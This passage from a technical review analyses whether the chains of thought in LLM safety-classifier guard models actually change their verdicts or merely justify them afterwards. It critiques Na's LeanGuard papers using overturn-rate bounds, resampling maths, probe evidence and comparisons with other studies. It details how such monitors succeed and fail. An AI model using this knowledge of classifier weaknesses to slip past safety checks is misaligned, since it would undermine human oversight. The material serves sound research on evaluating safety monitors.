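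The gap between the readings widens as initial errors become rarer. If a guard is right on 96% of inputs before reasoning, an average overturn rate of 5% is enough for the chain to fix every mistake. Harmful prompts are usually rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the initial verdict is "unharmful" for all 1,000. If the chain corrects those ten verdicts and changes no others, recall rises from 0% to 100%, but the overturn rate is 1%, so the guard is self-consistent by Na's condition with ε = 0.01.

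On both readings, accuracy cannot change by more than the share of verdicts that change, so reasoning can raise or lower it by at most ε. But 5 points is a large difference in this field. Na scored the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner at an F1 of 82.05 and a label-only model on the same base at 81.42. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but a difference of 0.63 points would be well within the limit. Na's direct comparison of training with and without chains counts against a benefit from reasoning, and the self-consistency condition adds little to that evidence.

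### Inherited errors

Na derives a corollary about mislabelled training examples. If bad labels make the initial verdict wrong more often, the final verdict inherits those errors at a rate of at least

(1 − ε) · Pr[ŷ0 wrong]

so, Na argues, a chain offers no protection against label noise. This formula again needs an overturn rate of at most ε among the wrong verdicts. On the average reading, the most that follows is

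Pr[ŷ0 wrong] − ε

In the example above, the guard inherits at least 171 errors by Na's formula and at least 130 by the weaker one. Suppose bad labels raise the number of initial errors from 180 to 250. At least 237 of them then remain by Na's formula and at least 200 by the weaker one. Under the weaker formula, reasoning could therefore undo 50 of the 70 errors the bad labels added.

Both calculations assume that ε stays the same when the training labels get worse, but it may change. A guard trained on chains that justify wrong labels might overturn more or fewer of its initial verdicts.

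Na corrupted up to 30% of the training labels, which lowered LeanGuard's F1 from 83.04 to 80.56 and that of a smaller model, T5, from 80.02 to 75.43. This is good evidence that a label-only guard can tolerate noisy labels. But both models gave labels without reasoning chains, so the experiment doesn't compare label-only guards with reasoning guards trained on the same noisy labels.

### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

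Two classifiers that are usually right must usually agree. If their accuracies are a and b, at least one of them is wrong on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of inputs. On all other inputs both give the correct label. They therefore agree on at least

a + b − 1

of inputs. Two guards that are each 97.5% accurate must agree on at least 95%. They could come from different companies and share no code or data, and each would still match the other's verdicts often enough to pass Na's test at ε = 0.05. On easy inputs, then, a high rate of agreement between initial and final verdicts is no sign that one produced the other.

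The same rate of agreement is stronger evidence of shared errors when accuracy is lower. If a guard is 82% accurate both before and after reasoning, its two verdicts must agree on at least 64% of inputs. If the errors before and after were independent, two-label verdicts would both be right on 67.24% of inputs and both wrong on 3.24%, so they would agree on 70.48%. A guard that keeps 95% of its verdicts at this accuracy is making mostly the same mistakes before and after reasoning.

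Post-hoc reasoning would look like this, but shared mistakes have other causes too. Some test labels are wrong, so any competent guard will appear to make an error on those inputs. Some prompts mislead nearly every model. A separate label-only guard trained on the same data would be a useful comparison. If its verdicts matched the reasoning guard's final verdicts on 93% of inputs, a 95% match between the reasoning guard's own initial and final verdicts would be unremarkable. The reasoning guard's closer agreement with its own first answer would need explaining if the label-only guard matched its final verdicts on only 75% of inputs.

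### A chain adds no information about the true label

The other part of Observation 1 is that the conditional mutual information I(Y; R | X) is zero. This quantity measures how much learning the chain, R, reduces uncertainty about the true label, Y, when one already has the input, X. The model writes the chain from the input with some random sampling, and once the input is given, that sampling doesn't depend on the true label. The result is an instance of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else.

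The result assumes that the chain draws only on the model and its input. If a guard looks up a web address or queries a database while it reasons, the chain can bring in new facts, and I(Y; R | X) can be greater than zero.

The argument also requires Y to be the true label. If Y were the guard's own verdict, the equation would state that the verdict does not depend on the chain, which is the claim of idleness and does not follow from the data processing inequality. In the paracetamol example, the chain added no information about the true label beyond what was in the question, but it still determined the guard's answer.

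The equation holds for the true label, but it would also hold if the chain always led to the right answer. Long division adds no information to the two numbers, which already determine the quotient, yet most people need to write it out. Na acknowledges that the argument is "almost definitional" and that a chain could still help by making the decision easier to compute. Na relies on the guard's measured self-consistency to rule that out. The information argument therefore gives no evidence that reasoning never corrects errors.

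### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for limits on computing power. Its example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The encrypted messages are useless to anyone whose computing power is limited.

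Their definition starts with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to run. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability to every possible label. Its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the true label, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve. Usable information is the improvement over predicting with no input at all, written ∅:

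I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If the predictor family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing the input can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the data processing inequality still holds because processing can make existing information more usable without creating new information.

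For a guard, V is roughly the set of functions that the network can compute in a single pass. The quantity of interest is how much the chain helps when the input is already available:

H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional measure of this kind, which can be positive even when I(Y; R | X) is zero.

Suppose a company requires its support bot to answer customers in the language they used, and a classifier has to flag replies that don't match. Every request and reply is in French or English, and all four combinations are equally common. The classifier receives two facts, whether the request is in French and whether the reply is in French, but it can only add them up with weights and turn the total into a probability. No choice of weights improves on giving each label a probability of one half, because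 neither fact alone is evidence of a mismatch and a weighted sum cannot represent whether the two differ. The information usable by this classifier is zero, although the two facts together determine the label.

Now suppose the classifier writes two notes before it answers. The first records whether a French request got an English reply, and the second whether an English request got a French reply. A weighted sum with a threshold can compute each note, and another can compute the verdict, which is "mismatch" if either note is true. The notes raise the usable information from zero to one bit, but they add no ordinary mutual information.

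The example also shows that a useful chain must split a task the classifier cannot do in one step into several steps that it can do. A single note saying "mismatch" would not help, because writing that note is as hard as giving the label.

### Serial computation

Language models are more powerful than a weighted sum, but they are also limited in what they can compute in one pass. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that run each token through a fixed stack of layers. An operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations fit into a pass. When the model writes an intermediate result in its chain of thought, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there.

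Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise with Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Without a chain, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can, and such circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. With a chain of T steps, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof assigns one gate to each step. The model looks up the gate's two input values in the original input or earlier in the chain, computes the gate's output and writes it down.

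The length of the chain also affects what a transformer can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates a stored state. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Some of these results assume a slightly modified transformer, and the claim that the chain is necessary depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

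A content policy with nested exceptions looks like a natural case for a chain. Suppose a post is harmful if it explains how to make a weapon (W), unless it is historical (H), unless it gives working quantities (Q), unless those quantities are already in school textbooks (T):

harmful = W and not (H and not (Q and not T))

If all four conditions are true of a post, a chain can start from the innermost bracket, "Q and not T". This is false because the quantities are in textbooks, so the historical exception applies and the post is not harmful. If the other three conditions stayed true but the quantities were not in textbooks, "Q and not T" would be true, the historical exception would no longer apply, and the post would be harmful.

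However, this kind of policy has a shortcut. The first false condition, in the order W, H, Q, T, determines the label. If it is H or T, the post is harmful. If it is W or Q, or if none is false, the post is not harmful. A network can check all the conditions at the same time, so in principle even a very long list of nested exceptions does not require a chain.

Serial work is needed when rules depend on the results of other rules. For example, whether quantities count as "working" might depend on a rule about the writer's expertise, which depends on a rule about the forum. The general form of this is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. Researchers widely believe that no network of fixed depth can solve it for circuits of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar example, a problem built from rules of the form "if these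 facts hold, so does this one".

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the circuit value problem and three other tasks. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write the intermediate results first. A control group received the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not read them back, which separates the benefit of more instruction from that of more computation. On the three tasks the researchers expected to be serial, including circuit value, writing out the steps always beat the control, and the gain was largest for models with few layers. On one of these tasks, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed around 20%, the level of guessing.

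None of this shows that a guard model benefits from its chain of thought in practice. The theorems concern problems whose size grows without limit. A model with thirty layers can carry out a fair number of dependent steps in one pass, perhaps enough for most moderation policies. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

If ŷ0 is the no-chain verdict, the self-consistency condition limits how much the extra computation can help. Every error the computation fixes is an overturned verdict, so if at most a fraction ε of verdicts are overturned, it can fix errors on at most a fraction ε of inputs. There is no such limit if ŷ0 is the averaged verdict, which already includes the chains' work.

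Na also argues directly that moderation has no serial structure. When Na projected LeanGuard's internal representation onto a single line, a randomly chosen harmful input scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.6% of the time. The two classes are therefore almost linearly separable, and Na infers that there is no serial structure for a chain to use. But LeanGuard's training pushes its last layer to separate the classes linearly, because linear output units compute the label from it. The separability therefore doesn't show how many dependent steps came before that layer. LeanGuard's overall score is better evidence, because it shows that one pass is enough for most inputs in the current benchmarks, though it doesn't show whether a chain could help with the rest.

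### Where chains have helped

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. In their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, up to 95% of the gain on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, came from questions with an equals sign in the text or in the model's output.

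They also looked for the source of the gain. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short program, and then either answer at once or work through the plan step by step. On many tasks, most of the improvement came from carrying out the steps, and little came from the plan alone. Passing the plan to an external solver usually worked better still. These results fit the theory of serial computation well. The few exceptions outside mathematics and logic also tended to involve combining several judgements. One was a set of moral questions that each ask about two scenarios, and another was a task on legal arguments.

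Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to reason. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, often with large gains on simple serial tasks. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. But a chain does not always help, even on tasks of this type. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested character-level operations such as checking for palindromes. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.819 with thinking and 0.899 without. The paper's explanation is that when a model can nearly always do a task directly, the chain mostly adds variation.

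The gains from reasoning on ordinary labelling tasks have been small. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven prompting strategies on five text-classification datasets covering topics, question types, sentiment and sarcasm. Simple chains and majority votes typically added 1 to 3 points for large models, while more elaborate methods often did no better than direct answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared two reasoning models with the best non-reasoning ones on five datasets and found mostly slight differences, few statistically significant. The difficulty of the labels seems to matter. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking mode did worse than direct answers in 36–57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks, but in only 14% on complex emotion recognition.

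The results closest to Na's come from guards. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used general-purpose models to screen prompts for attacks and found that thinking lowered F1 for every model it tested. It either limited thinking to 1,024 tokens or used a low-effort setting, so longer chains might do better.

In a follow-up on guards that also read images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na proposes that a chain is worth generating when a decision needs intermediate results that are not already explicit in the input. Evidence that a reply is harmful is usually in the reply itself, so little remains to work out. Na's label-only guard scored 77.31 on harmful replies, against 76.56 for a reasoning guard. On harmful requests, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.71 against 75.91, mainly because of images. Na suspects this is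 due to how the models process images, since the reasoning guard placed almost no attention on the image when it gave its verdict. But the two guards have different base models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chain.

These studies leave open a possibility that Na raised at the outset, that current guard benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning. *DecisionPivot* (2026), which tests models on groups of contrasting cases and on established public tasks, gives this some support. On a balanced subset of the contrasting cases, GLM-5.3 reached a pair accuracy of 93.5% at a higher reasoning setting and 81.5% at its lowest. In a comparison of two chat modes, the one that could reason at length scored 86.9% on the contrasting cases, against 75.4% for the other, but 58.9 against 59.4 on the public tasks. The runs with more reasoning also had a larger output limit and different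 sampling settings, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the large gap between the two modes on the contrasting cases did not appear on the public tasks.

How much reasoning helps on hard judgements also seems to depend on the model. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) asked models to sort astronomical observations into five classes, and extended reasoning added 7 to 12 points for three of the largest, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), more reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models but barely changed those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 went from explaining 0.35 of the variation in outcomes to explaining 0.49. Na's experiments on chains in text moderation used models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what a much stronger model could do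 with a chain.

A stronger reasoner may still misread a policy. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on patterns of inference, including some on which formal logic and ordinary usage disagree, with 20 examples of each pattern. Reasoning models were almost perfect where the two agree but tended to follow formal logic where they conflict. One pattern starts from "You are obliged to tell the truth" and concludes "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie". Standard formal logic accepts this step and ordinary speakers reject it, but every model rejected it in fewer than half of its answers on average. Moderation policies state many obligations and permissions in everyday language, so a guard that reasoned this way could turn a rule that moderators must remove a post into a rule that they must remove it or leave it up.

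## Whether safety classifiers keep their initial verdict

Na's argument that reasoning hardly ever corrects a guard's mistakes depends on the claim that real guards rarely overturn their initial verdict. Na tested this claim in two papers, the LeanGuard study of text-only guards and a follow-up on guards that also read images.

The experiments give good evidence that small guards can be about as accurate without chains of thought. The evidence on whether reasoning overturns a guard's initial verdict is much weaker, because Na never compared the same guard's verdicts with and without a chain. Accuracy figures that Chegini and colleagues published for a similar guard imply that reasoning changed at least 5.8% of its verdicts, and possibly many more.

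### One base model, trained with and without chains

Na trained every model on the 127,465 examples of the GuardReasoner corpus, in which GPT-4o wrote each chain to support the correct labels. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B to write the chain and then the labels, and another to write the labels alone, using the same data, optimiser and training schedule for both. Na calls this a same-base comparison, since neither model has the advantage of a larger base or better data.

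Na repeated the comparison on T5-base, an older and smaller model. LeanGuard is built on ModernBERT-large, which cannot generate text, so it was trained only on labels.

| Base model | Parameters | Chain, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | cannot write one | 82.90 |

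The scores are average F1 over three tasks (harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals) and 13 public test sets. Each score is the mean of three training runs.

On Llama, the chain made no visible difference. With only three runs per setting and a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, a true difference of nearly a point in either direction would still fit the data. Na concludes that a chain brings no measurable gain "at both 1.24B and 3B", but only the 1.24B comparison uses the same base model. At 3B, Na compares the released GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with LeanGuard, which differs in both design and pretraining.

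T5 scored about 7 points lower with a chain of thought. Na suspects exposure bias: in training, the model always continues from a well-written reference chain, but in use it continues from its own chain, including any mistakes. The drop supports the view that chains are not worth writing. But if flawed chains lead T5 to wrong labels, its labels depend on its chains, and the reasoning is changing verdicts for the worse rather than justifying verdicts already settled.

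In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA ran a same-base comparison before Na did, using a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although Na presents the comparison as one that earlier work on reasoning guards had left out. They also trained a dual-mode guard on chains for half of its examples and bare labels for the other half. A marker at the start of the prompt tells the guard whether to reason.

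| Training | Chain written in use? | F1, standard safety tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | no | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Chains and labels | yes | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Dual-mode | no | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode | yes | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, the guard trained on reasoning chains scored 0.9 points higher on Na's 0-to-100 scale than the guard trained only on labels. Sreedhar and colleagues count this as a benefit of reasoning, while Na found no benefit. The two results are compatible given how uncertain Na's estimate is, and both suggest that the effect on standard tests is small.

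The effect was larger on custom policies, where the guard applies written rules it did not see in training. One of the two test sets, CoSA, includes settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs or a legal case that requires graphic descriptions. The dual-mode guard scored 0.832 on CoSA without a chain and 0.865 with one. Both modes use the same weights, so the chain must have changed some verdicts, mostly for the better. On the other custom test set, the guard scored slightly lower with a chain (0.870) than without one (0.877).

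The dual-mode guard scored 1.5 points higher on the standard tests than the guard trained on labels alone, even when it didn't write a chain. Training on chains may therefore help a guard even when it doesn't write one. This makes the same-base comparison ambiguous, because Na's two Llama models differ both in their training data and in what they write before answering. If the difference in training data raised accuracy and the difference in writing lowered it, the two effects could cancel out and leave the scores equal.

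### Whether resampled chains agree

If a guard's verdict depends on its chain of thought, a different chain should sometimes lead to a different verdict. Na's resampling test is based on this idea. A majority vote over new chains changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs, which the paper's conclusion describes as how often the guard overturns its "first-glance verdict".

In the follow-up, Na sampled five chains per input from GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard that reads images and text, and compared their verdicts in pairs to estimate the resample disagreement, φ. The estimate was 2.5% on text and 7.8% on images. Na infers that the guard's verdict was fixed before it generated any text.

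That inference does not follow, because resampling compares chains with other chains and never with the initial verdict. Let q be the probability that a chain for some input ends in "harmful". Two independent chains disagree if the first ends in "harmful" and the second does not, or the reverse. Each of these happens with probability q(1 − q), so

φ = 2q(1 − q)

The overturn rate for that input is q if the initial verdict is "unharmful", because every chain that ends in "harmful" overturns it, and 1 − q if the initial verdict is "harmful". But φ is the same in both cases, since swapping q and 1 − q leaves the formula unchanged. Setting φ = 0.05 gives q = 2.6% or q = 97.4%. A disagreement of 5% could therefore come from a guard that nearly always keeps its initial verdict on that input or from one that nearly always overturns it.

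Suppose a user asks how White can crush Black before move 20. Without a chain of thought, the safety classifier labels the question "harmful" because of its wording. In 98% of its chains of thought, it identifies the question as being about chess and answers "unharmful". Two randomly chosen chains therefore disagree only 3.9% of the time, even though nearly all of them correctly overturn the initial verdict.

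Over many inputs, the range between the two solutions fills in. The table shows four invented guards with the same φ.

| How often chains depart from the initial verdict | φ | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% of chains on every input | 5% | 2.6% |
| Half of the chains on 10% of inputs, none on the rest | 5% | 5% |
| Half of the chains on 10% of inputs, all chains on another 30%, none on the rest | 5% | 35% |
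| 97.4% of chains on every input | 5% | 97.4% |

The last guard is unrealistic because almost all of its initial or final verdicts would have to be wrong. The third is more plausible, especially for a guard trained to answer only after a chain of thought.

Resampling gives a lower limit on the overturn rate, because if chains disagree, some of them must depart from the initial verdict, whatever it was. Na's figures imply an overturn rate of at least 1.3% on text and at least 4.1% on images. However, Na needs an upper limit, and φ doesn't provide a useful one.

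The 5.08% from the first paper is harder to interpret, because Na does not give the number of chains in the vote. If Na compared a single chain's verdict with a vote over many, the figure is the average share of chains that end in the less common label, and φ would lie between 5.1% and 9.6%. If Na compared two majority votes, φ could be higher still, since a vote is more stable than a single chain.

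GuardReasoner's training also gives a reason to expect its chains to agree. In a second stage of training, Liu and colleagues sampled several chains per example and kept the examples where some chains ended in the right label and others in the wrong one. They then trained the model to prefer the chains with the right label. This teaches the model to reach the same verdict each time, whether or not it would have given that verdict without a chain.

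Sreedhar and colleagues saw similar stability in their own guard. When they sampled four chains for each training example, all four gave the correct label on 85% of the examples. They took these to be unambiguous examples that the guard had learned well. They may be right, but four correct chains are equally consistent with the guard's initial verdict being wrong or right.

High disagreement would not have shown that reasoning was useful either. The 7.8% disagreement on images may arise because the chains catch different details in a picture, or because they describe it wrongly at random. Na reads it as a sign that the chain affects the verdict slightly more where perception is harder, but φ does not distinguish useful variation from noise.

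### Where the reasoning guard still leads

Na also compared the accuracy of GuardReasoner-VL-3B with that of ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters trained on the same examples without their chains. The comparison includes the Eco variant of GuardReasoner-VL, which writes slightly shorter chains.

| Test inputs | ResponseGuard-2B | GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Eco variant |
|---|---|---|---|
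| Replies, text | 79.71 | 78.83 | 79.31 |
| Replies, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 | 72.01 |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 | 78.43 |
| Prompts, harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 | 66.79 |
| Prompts, with images | 82.41 | 86.47 | 85.82 |

ResponseGuard leads on text replies because of its results on the two largest test sets, while the reasoning guards do slightly better on the other three. The reasoning guards have their biggest leads on prompts with images. The label-only guard uses far less compute on every test set. On the same graphics card, it took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard generated about 238 tokens and took 10 seconds.

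Na attributes the gap on images to perception, partly because the reasoning guard puts only about 6% of its attention on the image at the verdict, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly. But the verdict comes after the chain, which may already describe the image. If the chain includes "the picture shows a home-made bomb", the guard can use that text to reach a verdict without attending to the picture again, so low attention at that point would be expected. Na does caution that attention alone cannot prove the guard ignores the image.

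The Eco variant's chains are only about a tenth shorter than the full version's, but it scored 4 points lower on harmful images. Two reasoning guards from the same family can evidently differ by this much, which suggests another reason not to attribute the whole gap to the chain.

Na's other evidence is that the length of a chain is almost uncorrelated with whether the verdict is correct (−0.03). Na treats a label-only guard as the limiting case, a chain of length zero, and infers that the reasoning tokens make little difference. This inference would be fair if the guard chose chain lengths at random, but if it writes more on harder inputs, the correlation could be zero even though reasoning helps. Suppose easy prompts get 100 tokens and hard ones get 300, and that without a chain the guard would be right on 85% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones. If reasoning raises accuracy on hard prompts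 to 85% and leaves it unchanged on easy ones, length and correctness are uncorrelated, but the chain has corrected a quarter of the verdicts on hard prompts.

A better test would vary the length for the same inputs. Sreedhar and colleagues came close when they trained guards on reference chains shortened to one sentence. On the standard tests, these guards scored 0.841, the same as guards trained on full chains of about 15 sentences. On custom policies, they scored 0.854, while the guards trained on full chains scored 0.878. Na is therefore probably right that most of the text is unnecessary for familiar policies, but these results don't show whether the remaining sentence matters.

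### The flat probe reading

Na's remaining evidence that the verdict comes first is the linear probe, whose confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the verdict. This constant reading could also come from a probe that tracks the topic or one that detects nothing. A probe that finds no useful signal minimises its training error by always returning the share of harmful inputs in its training data, so if that share were about two thirds, it would return about 0.67 at every token. High accuracy in predicting the final verdict on individual inputs from the early reading would rule out this second explanation, but Na does not report that accuracy.

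The average can also stay flat while readings on individual inputs move in opposite directions. If the reading rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on some inputs and falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on an equal number of others, the average stays at 0.7 throughout.

Chegini and colleagues interrupted the chains of a guard trained on the GuardReasoner corpus after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". On harmless inputs that the guard eventually flagged, this probability rose steadily along the chain. If the guard had fixed its verdict before the chain, the probability should have been high from the start. The high final values are expected, because the researchers chose inputs whose chains ended in "unsafe".

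The early reading also comes too late to support Na's conclusion. Na took it from a token inside the chain, so even a perfect probe would show only that the guard had decided soon after it began to write. The first sentence of a chain often states what the user is asking for, and for many prompts that step may determine the label.

### Stated limits and other findings

Na limits the conclusions to guards fine-tuned to write a chain of thought, and excludes models that reason at length at inference time, call tools or check their answers with a verifier. Na also accepts that LeanGuard's lead over GuardReasoner may come partly from newer pretraining, and so claims only that a small classifier is sufficient. The follow-up is narrower, since it tested one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks. Na describes its comparison with ResponseGuard as evidence about the chain "rather than a controlled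 ablation", and leaves open whether the post-hoc pattern holds more widely.

Na acknowledges that Observation 1 is only as strong as the 5% figure and the probe. Both measurements are also consistent with a guard that overturns many of its initial verdicts, so Na has not established that guards mostly justify what they had already decided. The accuracy finding doesn't depend on that claim and is better supported.

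As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated or replied to either paper. The closest independent work studies the related question of whether a guard needs to write out its reasoning. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard called CoLaGuard on the GuardReasoner corpus. They began with written chains and then replaced them, one reasoning step at a time, with a fixed number of hidden reasoning steps like those of REALGUARD, so the finished guard writes only labels. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 84.23 on harmful prompts, against 84.40 for GuardReasoner at the same size, and CoLaGuard ran almost 13 times as fast.

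This agrees with Na that a guard can work without written reasoning. But a guard may still need the extra computation, because CoLaGuard goes through six extra steps before it answers, and it learned those steps from written chains. Sai and colleagues themselves maintain that reasoning guards clearly outperform label-only ones, but they compare them with guards such as LLaMA Guard 3, which had different training data. Na's same-base comparison was designed to remove that difference.

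### The same guard with its chain removed

To make the missing measurement, a researcher would force a reasoning guard to give a verdict without a chain, then let it reason about the same input and check whether the label changes. Sampling several chains per input would give both φ and the overturn rate, and would show whether the chains agree because they keep the initial verdict or because they all overturn it. Liu and colleagues have released GuardReasoner's weights, so anyone with a suitable computer could do this.

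Chegini and colleagues collected data of this kind but reported only totals. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner corpus and measured its accuracy on nine test sets with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 80.56% with a chain and 76.92% without, but accuracy on some test sets changed much more, and in opposite directions. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.55% to 81.43%. On HarmBench, a set of replies to harmful requests, it lowered accuracy from 83.39% to 70.93%.

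These totals put limits on the overturn rate. If accuracy on a test set changes by 15 points, at least 15% of the verdicts on it must have changed. The average absolute change in accuracy across the nine test sets, weighted by number of examples, is 5.8 points, so at least 5.8% of this guard's verdicts differed with and without a chain. At most 42.5% differed, which is the sum of the two error rates, because the verdicts agree wherever both are right.

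The true overturn rate for this guard therefore lies between 5.8% and 42.5%, and even the lower limit is above the 5% that Na gives for GuardReasoner. The lower limit assumes that no two changes on a test set cancelled out. Some surely did, so the true rate is probably well above 5.8%.

The guard was trained on chains of thought, so part of the change may come from forcing it to answer without one. Fine-tuning made the original Llama model about 3 points less accurate on the same tests when it answered without a chain. Some of the "overturned" verdicts may therefore be poor guesses rather than real initial leanings. The guard is also larger than the ones Na tested.

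The dual-mode guard of Sreedhar and colleagues avoids this problem because it was trained to answer both with and without a chain of thought. Its F1 on the standard tests was almost the same in the two modes, 0.847 and 0.846. The scores could match because reasoning left the verdicts unchanged, or because it corrected some and spoiled about as many others, for example 40 of each in every thousand. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the two verdicts on each input, as Kazemi Rad and colleagues do when they mark each of their guard's verdicts as corrected or broken relative to its no-chain answer.

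## Counting the verdicts that reasoning corrects and those it spoils

Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared the verdicts of their guard model, AdaGuard, with and without a chain of thought on the same inputs, and checked both against a reference label. Reasoning changed about 40% of the verdicts on inputs that the model selected for reasoning, and it corrected only modestly more errors than it introduced.

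### Four outcomes

Let a be the guard's accuracy before reasoning. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong initial verdicts that end up right. The new-error rate, d, is the share of right initial verdicts that end up wrong. Every input then has one of four outcomes:

| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial verdict right | a(1 − d) | a·d (new error) |
| Initial verdict wrong | (1 − a)c (correction) | (1 − a)(1 − c) |

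Accuracy after reasoning is the sum of the left column. Subtracting a leaves the change in accuracy:

(1 − a)c − a·d

Suppose a guard is right on 820 of 1,000 inputs before reasoning, so a = 0.82, and its chains then change 50 verdicts.

| Corrections | New errors | c | d | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 27.8% | 0% | 87% |
| 25 | 25 | 13.9% | 3.0% | 82% |
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 6.1% | 77% |

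All three guards have an overturn rate of 5%. The guard whose reasoning corrects 25 verdicts and spoils 25 has the same accuracy as one whose reasoning never changes a verdict. An unchanged average score, such as Na found on the same base model, therefore does not show that reasoning leaves individual verdicts unchanged.

The formula also shows why an accurate guard is hard to improve. Reasoning raises accuracy only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a). At 82% accuracy, a chain must be 4.6 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one, and at 95% it must be 19 times as likely.

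When there are two labels, the share of verdicts that reasoning corrects is half the sum of the overturn rate and the change in accuracy, and the share it spoils is half their difference. For example, an overturn rate of 5% and a gain of one point mean that reasoning corrected 3% of verdicts and spoiled 2%. With more labels, a verdict can also move from one wrong label to another, so these formulas no longer hold in general.

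Accuracy figures alone still give lower limits on the shares of verdicts that reasoning corrects and spoils. With reasoning, the guard that Chegini and colleagues trained gained 15 points of accuracy on the OpenAI Moderation test set and lost 12 on HarmBench. If its forced answers count as its initial verdicts, its chains corrected at least 44% of the wrong verdicts on the OpenAI Moderation set and spoiled at least 14.9% of the right ones on HarmBench.

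### AdaGuard's comparison with its own direct verdicts

AdaGuard takes a user's message and an operator's list of policies, and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each policy. In its automatic mode, it first rates each policy's difficulty for that message as high or low. It then writes a chain of thought for the difficult policies and gives only a verdict for the rest.

The developers taught the model when to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for each answer it produces. Whenever the model chose to reason about a policy, they also sampled a second verdict on the same message and policy with reasoning turned off. The reward depended on how the two verdicts compared with the reference label.

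| Without a chain | With a chain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +1.5 |
| right | right, on a hard policy | +1.0 |
| right | right, on an easy policy | +0.8 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.75 |
| right | wrong | −1.25 |

"Hard" and "easy" here reflect how far three other models agreed on the verdict when the developers built the data. A policy that AdaGuard answers without reasoning earns +1.0 if the verdict is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. On a hard policy, these rewards therefore favour reasoning when

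(1 − a)c − a·d > (1 − a)/9

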